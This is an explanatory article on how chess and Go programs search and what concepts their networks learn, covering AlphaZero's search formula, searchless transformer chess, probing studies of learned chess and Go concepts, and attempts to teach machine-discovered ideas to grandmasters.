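*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the move's average score so far, *P* is the probability from the policy output, *N* is the number of visits to the position and *n* is the number of visits to the move. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried.

Suppose a position has 100 visits and *c* is 1.5. Move A has *P* = 0.60 and an average score of 0.50 from 80 visits. Move B has *P* = 0.05 and an average score of 0.55 from 4 visits.

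A: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 10/81 ≈ 0.61

B: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.70

The search examines B next, even though the network assigned A twelve times the probability. If the new simulation scores 0, a draw, B's average falls to 0.44 and its total to about 0.57, so the search goes back to A. If B keeps scoring 0.55, and we ignore the other moves, the search visits B seven times in a row before returning to A. When the search ends in a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

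A plausible-move generator could never return to a move it had discarded, but in AlphaZero a low *P* only delays a move's first visit. √*N* keeps growing while the move's *n* stays at zero, so the search eventually visits every legal move with some probability.

It can take a long time for the search to try an unlikely move, though. Suppose the search treats an untried move as a draw and the favourite's value stays at 0.50. With *c* at 1.5, the search first tries a move with a probability of 1 in 1,000 after about 111,000 visits, which takes about two seconds at AlphaZero's match speed. For a move at 1 in 10,000, it takes about 11 million visits, or three minutes. Deeper in the tree, where each position gets far fewer visits, the search may never try such a move. During training, the program adds random noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree so that it sometimes tries moves it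 would otherwise have skipped.

AlphaZero also averages scores, a method that picks the wrong move in the first section's small tree. MCTS largely avoids this error because it concentrates its visits on the best replies. If Black has replies worth +3 and −1, and 95 of 100 visits go to the −1 reply, the average is −0.8, close to the minimax answer of −1.

Averaging may even be an advantage when a neural network supplies the scores. Silver and colleagues note that such a network can make odd errors, and that minimax passes the largest ones up to the top of the tree. For example, if ten replies are all worth 0 but the network scores one at −0.5, minimax returns −0.5, whereas an even average gives −0.05. This might explain why MCTS and neural networks worked together in AlphaZero after each had fallen short separately. Earlier chess programs that used MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs,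 and alpha-beta programs with neural networks had lost out to faster ones with hand-written evaluation.

### A thousand times fewer positions

In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation, in which the speeds were 60,000 and 60 million. In the main match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which gave it about 57% of the points, a clear but fairly modest lead. Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the TCEC championship and three hours per game. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

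In the more striking test, AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and still won, after searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. This is good evidence that choosing carefully which positions to search can replace a great deal of search, and it supports Newell, Shaw and Simon's case for selection.

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's approach "arguably a more humanlike approach to searching" and credit the idea to Shannon. The comparison has some merit, but people search far fewer positions than AlphaZero. VentureBeat reported an estimate by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that a grandmaster looks at only about 100 positions per decision. The master in de Groot's study considered 44. AlphaZero searches 600 times as many positions in one second as Hassabis estimates a grandmaster considers in a whole decision.

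AlphaZero had also searched extensively during training, before the match began. If its 44 million training games averaged 100 moves each, counting both players' moves, it ran about 3.5 trillion simulations at 800 per move. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many games. Human masters learn which moves matter from far less experience, so they presumably learn it in some other way.

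Unlike the search in Wilkins's Paradise, AlphaZero's search does not work towards goals; it applies the same formula in every simulation. The network could still contain something like a plan, but we can't tell from the speed figures. Those figures also exaggerate the contrast with Stockfish, which was itself quite selective because it used search extensions and move reductions. AlphaZero also does much more computation per position than Stockfish, on a different type of chip, so searching a thousandth as many positions does not reduce the work by the same factor.

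Strong players found AlphaZero's moves more human than those of other engines. DeepMind's article *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler on the program's "very human sense of consistent purpose", and Kasparov was pleased that its dynamic style resembled his own. In shogi, however, the champion Yoshiharu Habu noticed that it moved its king to the centre of the board, against accepted theory. These players were all judging the moves AlphaZero played, not how it chose them.

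### Move 37

The best-known case of a learned program choosing a move that people would not is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players. The move astonished people who followed the match. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by History of Information. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as just a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

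AlphaGo could make that estimate because it had learned from human games which moves people tend to play, and it used those predictions to guide its search. A program that kept only the moves a professional might consider would have discarded this one. AlphaGo's search instead looked at the positions that could follow, and its judgement of them outweighed the low probability. (Its settings differed from those in the worked example, so the three-minute wait doesn't carry over directly.)

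That judgement can't have come from human games alone. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move during self-play, and that another training run with different random choices might never have explored such moves. So the search could depart from human habit because self-play had already taught the program something that human games had not.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game, after his own move 78, which the developers also rated at 1 in 10,000. The figure measures how rarely people would play a move, so a low figure does not show that a person couldn't find it.

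### How strong is a network with no search?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to play chess without searching. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million weights. The training data came from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, which produced about 15 billion scores. The network learned to predict a move's score from the position. During play, it scores each legal move once, and the program picks the best without examining any replies.

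The program reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the game. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

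Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2299. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned the label for several reasons. The higher rating came from about 150 games against people who seek out bots to play, an unusual group of players. Lichess ratings also tend to be higher than those of the international chess federation, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. The program also used some search. The network couldn't distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one and sometimes failed to make progress in won positions, so when its top five moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

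The team replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people of all levels. The critic accepted this and updated the post. The label seems fair for blitz against people, and Ruoss and colleagues limit it in roughly this way in the later version of their paper. It is doubtful at slower speeds because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, more time to think helps a grandmaster but not a program without search.

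Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of it, each with and without search. "Policy alone" means playing the move with the highest probability, and "value alone" means scoring the position after each legal move and playing the move that scores best.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
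| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

On this scale, the 270-million-weight transformer scored 2299, about the same as Leela's policy network. Against bots on Lichess, Leela's policy network reached 2224, compared with 2620 for Leela with search. Monroe and colleagues rated a newer Leela network higher, at 2374 with policy alone and 2466 with value alone, on a scale they tied to that of Ruoss and colleagues. With policy alone, this network needs one pass per move and less than a fiftieth of the transformer's computation.

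Search still adds a great deal. Leela with 400 simulations is rated 566 Elo points above its policy network alone, so it should score about 96% against it. Even when the networks play without searching, much of their skill comes from earlier searches. Leela's network learned from self-play games that used MCTS, and computing the transformer's training scores took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time.

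### The engines of 2026

Stockfish has since adopted a neural network too, but has kept its alpha-beta search. Ruoss and colleagues write that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics, and that its specialised design makes it very fast. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, report that Stockfish 18 evaluates millions of positions a second with such a network. Version 19 followed in September 2026. Leela has improved its network but kept AlphaZero's method, in which the network both proposes moves and scores positions. Monroe and colleagues found that their new network design added more than 100 rating points to the full engine.

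Leela beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the 2019 TCEC final and 52.5–47.5 in the 2020 final. Stockfish has won all twelve seasons since, up to the one that ended in April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final. Leela did not qualify for the 2026 final, where Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41.

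Leela remains close behind. It scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying league, though over only a few games, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). With the new network it has also won a TCEC knockout cup and two other TCEC tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Comparisons are never quite even, because Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs, and the organisers have to decide how much of each is fair. Still, Stockfish's long run of titles shows that a program can be the best in the world at chess without searching as selectively as AlphaZero did, if it has learned to judge positions well.

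## Do self-taught game networks learn the concepts that human players use?

Game networks trained by self-play learn many of the concepts that human players use. Researchers have found the concepts of material, threats and mobility in AlphaZero's chess network, and standard human patterns in networks for Go and Hex. It is less clear whether the networks use these concepts as people do. The usual list of chess concepts also explains only part of how a strong network evaluates a position.

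AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess from only the rules and its own games. If its network contains something like king safety, the most likely source is chess itself. By contrast, some units in image-recognition networks respond to mountain tops or snow, but those networks learned from photographs that people had taken and sorted into categories, so the human concepts may have come from the data.

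### Reading concepts off the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues from DeepMind and Google looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network with the help of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one scores how freely the pieces can move.

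The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. These concepts are the engine's scores for material, king safety, mobility, threats and so on, with separate versions for each side and phase of the game, plus the total score that combines them. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including ones for forks, pins, open files and weak pawns.

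The positions came from 100,000 human games that AlphaZero never trained on. The researchers ran the positions through its network and recorded the 16,384 activations in each of 20 layers. For every concept, they fitted a separate linear probe at each layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps. They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 new ones. The fitting procedure penalised weights, which pushed most of them to zero and kept the probe simple. A more powerful probe might compute the concept itself, and then its success would reveal little about the network.

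For concepts that take a range of values, the measure of success is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

Suppose three positions have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances of the true scores from their mean add up to 8, so *r*² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe that always predicted the mean would get 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

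They also ran two controls. First, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board, which is the network's input. If that probe does just as well, the network has contributed nothing. Second, they tested whether the probe could predict random numbers, which it should fail to do. The shorter journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), adds a comparison with the untrained network. All the information about a position is already on the board, so a network can't add any, but it can make the information easier to read. The comparisons with the raw board and the untrained network measure how much easier.

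### What AlphaZero learned, and in what order

A probe on layer 10 of the trained network could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an *r*² above 0.75. This is high for a score that combines a dozen hand-written parts and that AlphaZero had never encountered. Other probes could detect whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the next move.

Early in training, the probes found very little. Many concepts became readable from around step 32,000, and a second training run from a different random start gave closely matching results. Some concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of those involved pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. The penalty on the probes' weights may explain this, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track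 them. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the piece values they recovered settled close to the conventional ones (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) by training step 128,000. When they used Stockfish's broader scores, material mattered first, and king safety, mobility and threats became important only from around step 32,000.

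Kramnik reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, which the version from step 32,000 had largely corrected. He saw the next improvement, at step 64,000, mainly in king safety, and thought that by step 128,000 the program was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. His agreement is valuable because he judged the play before seeing any of the probe results.

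AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed as it trained, while the choice in recorded human games widened over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety in bits, where 20 equally likely moves give log₂ 20 = 4.32. AlphaZero started at that value and narrowed to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games between 1400 and 1800, almost everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, which gives 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had widened their choice to 1.87 bits. Some of this contrast comes from the records, because the early human figure rests on 135 games by relatively strong players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its time as a complete beginner.

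Different training runs also led to different openings. In one position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave a different reply at least 89%. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. Human players with the same understanding of chess also differ in this way, so different preferences are weak evidence of different concepts.

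### The queens that White could take

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of errors made by the layer 10 probe for Stockfish's total score, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish's evaluation function did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The likely explanation is that the two programs search differently. Stockfish resolves exchanges in its quiescence search, so its evaluation function can count a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search has no such step and may use the network to score a position halfway through an exchange of queens. The network therefore has to account for the coming capture, and the probe detected this. In these positions the network's evaluation was probably better than the human-written score that the probe was supposed to match. McGrath and colleagues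 examined only one probe in this way, the first they tried, so they hadn't searched for a favourable example.

### Do the deeper layers turn alien?

Most concepts in AlphaZero became easier to read over roughly the first ten layers and then stayed about as readable. A few, such as Stockfish's scores for threats and material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones.

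Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a stronger decline in another network and concluded, more dramatically, that early layers think like humans and "late layers think like aliens". They studied the searchless transformer from Ruoss and colleagues, which had learned from Stockfish's scores instead of self-play. The six concepts they tested were control of the centre, knight outposts, open files and diagonals, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on either side of the board. They fitted probes to 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. In the early layers, their best probe was about 80–85% accurate for the clearer concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, when guessing gives 50%.

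Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-annotated positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20%, and take this as a sign that the network memorises patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The drops in their results are smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaging about 7.6. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the largest drop is about 15%.

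A drop of this size is weak evidence about the network's understanding. The probes were trained on standard positions, so they may have failed rather than the network. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did even worse, but they had just 240 positions to learn from, and a fair comparison would limit the standard probes to 240 as well. Shannon thought that chess masters relied on familiar patterns too.

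The fading in deeper layers has an ordinary explanation too. Someone who multiplies 13 by 24 through repeated doubling works out 96 and 192 along the way, but neither number appears in the answer, 312. A network could likewise use control of the centre to judge a move and then keep only the judgement. McGrath and colleagues thought that AlphaZero had either used the information and discarded it or recoded it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

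Lomasov and colleagues' method makes fading especially likely. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens, and two of their three probes read only the token for the move that the network had chosen. By the last layers, this token needs to encode little more than the move's value, and the other 78 tokens could still encode the concepts. In the early layers, the same token may be enough to identify the concept. For example, if the chosen move pushes the b-pawn, the theme "advancement of the a, b or c pawns" is easy to guess.

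Their remaining probe reads all the tokens, and its accuracy also declines with depth. But it scores lower than the others even on standard positions, although it could in principle match the ordinary linear probe by ignoring every token except the one for the move. Its low scores are therefore a poor guide to what the network contains. Lomasov and colleagues also report no results for the raw board, an untrained network or random labels, so we can't tell how much of the early accuracy is due to the network. The early layers are close to the raw board, where even a simple probe may be able to find pawns in the centre.

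The paper also treats depth as skill, describing the network as less humanlike "as the transformer model becomes more capable". But all the layers belong to one network and contribute to every move, so layer 15 isn't a stronger player than layer 5. Testing this claim requires comparing weaker networks with stronger ones. McGrath and colleagues did so by following AlphaZero through training, and most concepts became easier to read from the network as it improved. Stockfish's threats score was an exception, becoming easier to read at first and then harder.

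### What would settle the question?

Two further experiments would help show why a concept fades. The first would apply a nonlinear probe, which can detect more complicated encodings, to the late layers. The second would erase the concept from the early layers and check whether the network chooses a different move.

| What happens to the concept | Nonlinear probe on late layers | Erasing the concept early on |
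|---|---|---|
| The network uses it, then discards it | Fails | Changes the move |
| The network recodes it | Succeeds | Changes the move |
| The network never uses it | Could succeed or fail | Makes no difference |

Only the last result would suggest that the network does not use the human concept to choose moves, and researchers would still have to find out what it does use. If the probe is nonlinear, they also need to train one on the raw board as a control, because the probe might compute the concept itself rather than read it from the network.

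Erasing a concept from a network is difficult. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations may put the network into a state it has never been in, causing the later layers to produce nonsense. Changing the chess position instead doesn't solve the problem, because chess concepts are interdependent. If a queen is shielding its king from an attack, for example, an experimenter cannot move the queen out of danger without exposing the king to check.

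### Does the network use what it contains?

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-style program for Hex had learned human concepts and whether it used them. In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite edges. New players learn patterns such as the bridge, where two pieces can be joined by filling either of the two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

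As a control for their probes, Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. Probes for nearly all the concepts did better on the real boards than on the shuffled ones. To test whether the program could also use the patterns, the researchers built 100 boards for each one, designed so that the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win.

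The program did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. Human players learn not to waste moves on these cells, but the fully trained program still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Training rewarded it for winning, and a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided. A strong program may therefore neglect a human concept because the concept rarely changes who wins.

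The network seems to have learned concepts that search found first. With search, the program began to pass the tests before probes could detect the concepts in its network and before the policy network could pass on its own. AlphaZero-style training also teaches the network to copy the search.

The Hex results also bear on the argument about alien layers. When a pattern could win the game at once, probes read it best in the final layers. When it was useful only in the long term, they read it best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see something similar in the AlphaZero results, where "in check" was most readable in later layers than material imbalance was. Lomasov and colleagues' six concepts are all matters of long-term strategy, so on this evidence they should fade before the end, even in a network that makes full use of them. (The networks differ in design, so the comparison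 is only suggestive.)

Even the Hex study doesn't connect a concept in the activations to a particular move. Lovering and colleagues note as a limitation that they didn't check whether the program misplays a pattern on the same boards where its network fails to represent it.

### The human concept or something that goes with it?

A probe can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. For instance, unsafe kings are probably more common when the queens are still on the board, so a probe for king safety might do fairly well by detecting queens. Testing the probe on new positions from the same kind of games won't expose the problem.

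Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected comments that volunteer reviewers had written on about 9,500 games of Go. They tried to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain any of 30 common Go terms. They compared a network trained to imitate human games with one trained through self-play.

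Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For "pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, both networks scored 0.91. For "ko", a repeating capture, the imitator scored 0.80 and the self-taught network 0.86. For "eye", an empty space surrounded by one player's stones, the scores were 0.67 and 0.73. A low score is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because reviewers often don't mention obvious things like eyes.

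The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the terms that were easy to predict from one network were also easy to predict from the other. This is some evidence that networks learn the same concepts from self-play as from human games. But part of the correlation must come from the words themselves, since a word like "up" is hard to predict from any network because it has many ordinary uses.

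Tomlin and colleagues also tested 60 ordinary words as controls. Most were harder to predict than the Go terms, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "eye" and "ko". The networks presumably have no concept that matches a reviewer's use of this word. Reviewers probably tend to use it when commenting on certain situations, and the probes detect those situations. The same could be true of some of the Go terms.

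Simple patterns, such as a row of four stones, were easiest to read in the early layers of both networks, but the terms that reviewers used were easiest to read in later layers. These results count against the idea that human concepts belong to the early layers.

A probe can also fail because the concept's definition is poor. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which has both a neural network and a hand-written evaluation function. A weighted sum of the concepts in that function explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

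This is consistent with the 0.75 for AlphaZero because the two studies made predictions in opposite directions. McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's activations contain most of the information needed to predict a human-written score, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson found that human-written scores are not enough to predict a network's evaluation. Both findings can be true of a network that contains the human concepts and much more.

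King safety was one of the worst matches. The hand-written measure of king safety explained about 2% of the variation in the network's evaluations, compared with about 9% of the variation in the hand-written function's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson then looked at positions where the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluations reflected the attack's prospects more realistically. They concluded that the network had found a different and better way to judge king safety. A strong human player might well agree with the network's evaluations, so the 2% figure measures agreement with a programmer's formula more than with human understanding.

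### Finding features without a list

Researchers can also work without a list of concepts, by breaking a network's activations into recurring parts and trying to name them. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero, with 36 parts per layer. One part in the third layer appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help work out exchanges. They couldn't explain most of the parts in the later layers. Some of these may be concepts people don't have, but the method is fairly crude, and the researchers say they may have chosen the wrong number of parts.

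Monroe and colleagues applied a newer technique to one of their Chessformer networks. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of two layers using a set of 8,192 features, with only a small share active at a time, and then identified which squares and positions activated each feature most strongly. They published descriptions of 38 features, chosen without regard to content. Six had no clear meaning and one was only partly clear. The rest had clear meanings, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square from which a knight could give check, and a king in danger of checkmate on the back rank.

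These features are much easier to recognise than AlphaZero's later parts, but they come from MAIA-3, a network that learned to predict the moves of human players. Human concepts help with that task whether or not they help with winning. Monroe and colleagues also chose two middle layers because early checks suggested that these were the easiest to interpret. The same analysis of the network they built for Leela, which learned from self-play games, would be a much better test of whether chess itself leads to human concepts. A search without a list of concepts might also find some that people lack, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looked for these.

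## Can people learn the concepts that only the machine has?

People can probably learn some of these concepts. In a small study with no comparison group, four of the world's best chess players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of concepts from its network. Professional Go players also improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Putting a machine's concepts into words is harder, and language models trying to explain an engine's moves often focus on irrelevant details of the board.

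### Looking outside the overlap

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues aimed to extract knowledge from AlphaZero that people lack and teach it to experts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Probes for known concepts can explore only the overlap, but the researchers wanted the knowledge that only the machine has. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as a possible example.

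"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. It leaves computing power aside and calls the other two "superhuman knowledge", so a new combination of familiar ideas counts as something only the machine knows. That seems reasonable, since most new ideas in chess are probably of this kind. But saying that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge in this sense is a weaker claim than saying it has concepts foreign to people.

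### Finding a concept without naming it

When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search tree contains the line of play it chose and others it rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the choice. The chosen line might make the pieces more active, for example, or avoid losing one. To find the concept, they compare the network's activations along the chosen line with those along a rejected line.

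They look for a vector *v*, a list of weights with one for each activation in a layer, which scores positions in the same way as a linear probe. Let *z*⁺ be the activations at some point in the preferred line and *z*⁻ those at the same point in a rejected line. The vector has to satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Many vectors do, so the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This sets most of the weights to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so the preferred line has to win by some margin for the method to work.)

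Suppose a layer has only three activations and each line is two moves long.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | +0.5, −0.4, 0 |
| After two moves | 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | +0.6, +0.6, −0.3 |

Only the leftmost activation is higher in the preferred line both times, so the method puts all the weight on that activation. Nobody has to label positions, because the search has already sorted the lines into better and worse.

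There are thousands of activations to choose from, so some vector will nearly always fit a single pair of lines by chance. The researchers therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected ones. They also used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other. Concepts found in these positions should therefore be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.

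Next they tested whether each concept could help a weaker player. They took an earlier version of the network that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the remaining concepts that they plotted, brief training on a small set of positions had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

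To remove concepts that people might already have, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation in human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of those remaining. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

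They also looked for evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something grandmasters' games lack, by comparing rank, the number of independent patterns in a set of activations. For example, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2, because the last is the sum of the others. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. The raw boards had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the difference arises inside the network.

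This is suggestive, but it measures novelty through a network trained on AlphaZero's games. The network may just represent familiar kinds of position in finer detail. The novelty filter has a similar bias, since the vectors also came from AlphaZero's games. A concept that passes the filter is probably unusual in human games, but people might still recognise it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The best evidence comes from a study in which Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the grandmasters had to work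 it out from the examples.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The preprint gives the last grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than the journal version suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and each change is a whole number of puzzles. Given those results, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero.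 A gain of that size is still unlikely to be pure luck.

A bigger problem is that no comparison group took both tests without the lessons. The grandmasters might have improved because they were warmed up, or because they realised that the answer was usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but think grandmasters are less prone to it because they look for non-obvious ideas anyway. Their own experiment with the weaker network suggests that it matters, because studying a concept's positions improved the network's moves in random positions too, and by more than studying random positions did. At least some of what the network learned was therefore general. A better test would give other grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and see whether they improved as much.

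"Correct" also meant agreeing with AlphaZero. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues counted a right move with wrong reasoning as wrong, which guards against lucky guesses but leaves more to the scorers' judgement. Agreeing with AlphaZero is usually a good sign, because it is much stronger than any person. But a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed with the final one in these positions, so the best move may not always have been clear. A person who matches AlphaZero's choices also won't necessarily win more games, especially if the plan that follows is difficult to carry out.

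### A queen for two lesser pieces

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe only loosely. The concept involves a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to a square where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

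Black's pawn has left a gap in the king's shelter, so this is not a wasted move, though it looks like one. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. After the sacrifice, White stands better if Black's pawn has advanced and is lost if it hasn't.

A chess player can follow all of this once someone points it out, and provoking a weakness is an old idea, but it is hard to see that it matters here. In another puzzle for the same concept, White eventually sacrifices a pawn from in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two examples have in common, and they suspect that a truly new concept may need a new word. Strong players often recognise things they can't define, and the grandmaster may have learned to recognise something that nobody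 involved could define.

Another concept fit less well with ordinary chess sense. White's queen and rooks were lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulled the queen back and began slowly moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This was the only plan that kept White's advantage, even though it gave Black time to reorganise. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

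### An experiment with a comparison group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of controlled test that the grandmaster study lacked, but with an easier task. Its 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few participants to find this strategy.

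The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the best strategy by trial and error. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the generation before, watched that player's moves and copied them. Participants knew the player they chose might be a machine, but not which players were. Every network was new, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

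Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and it spread to four others. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and nine of those populations still had it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In each later generation of the 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of people described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them.

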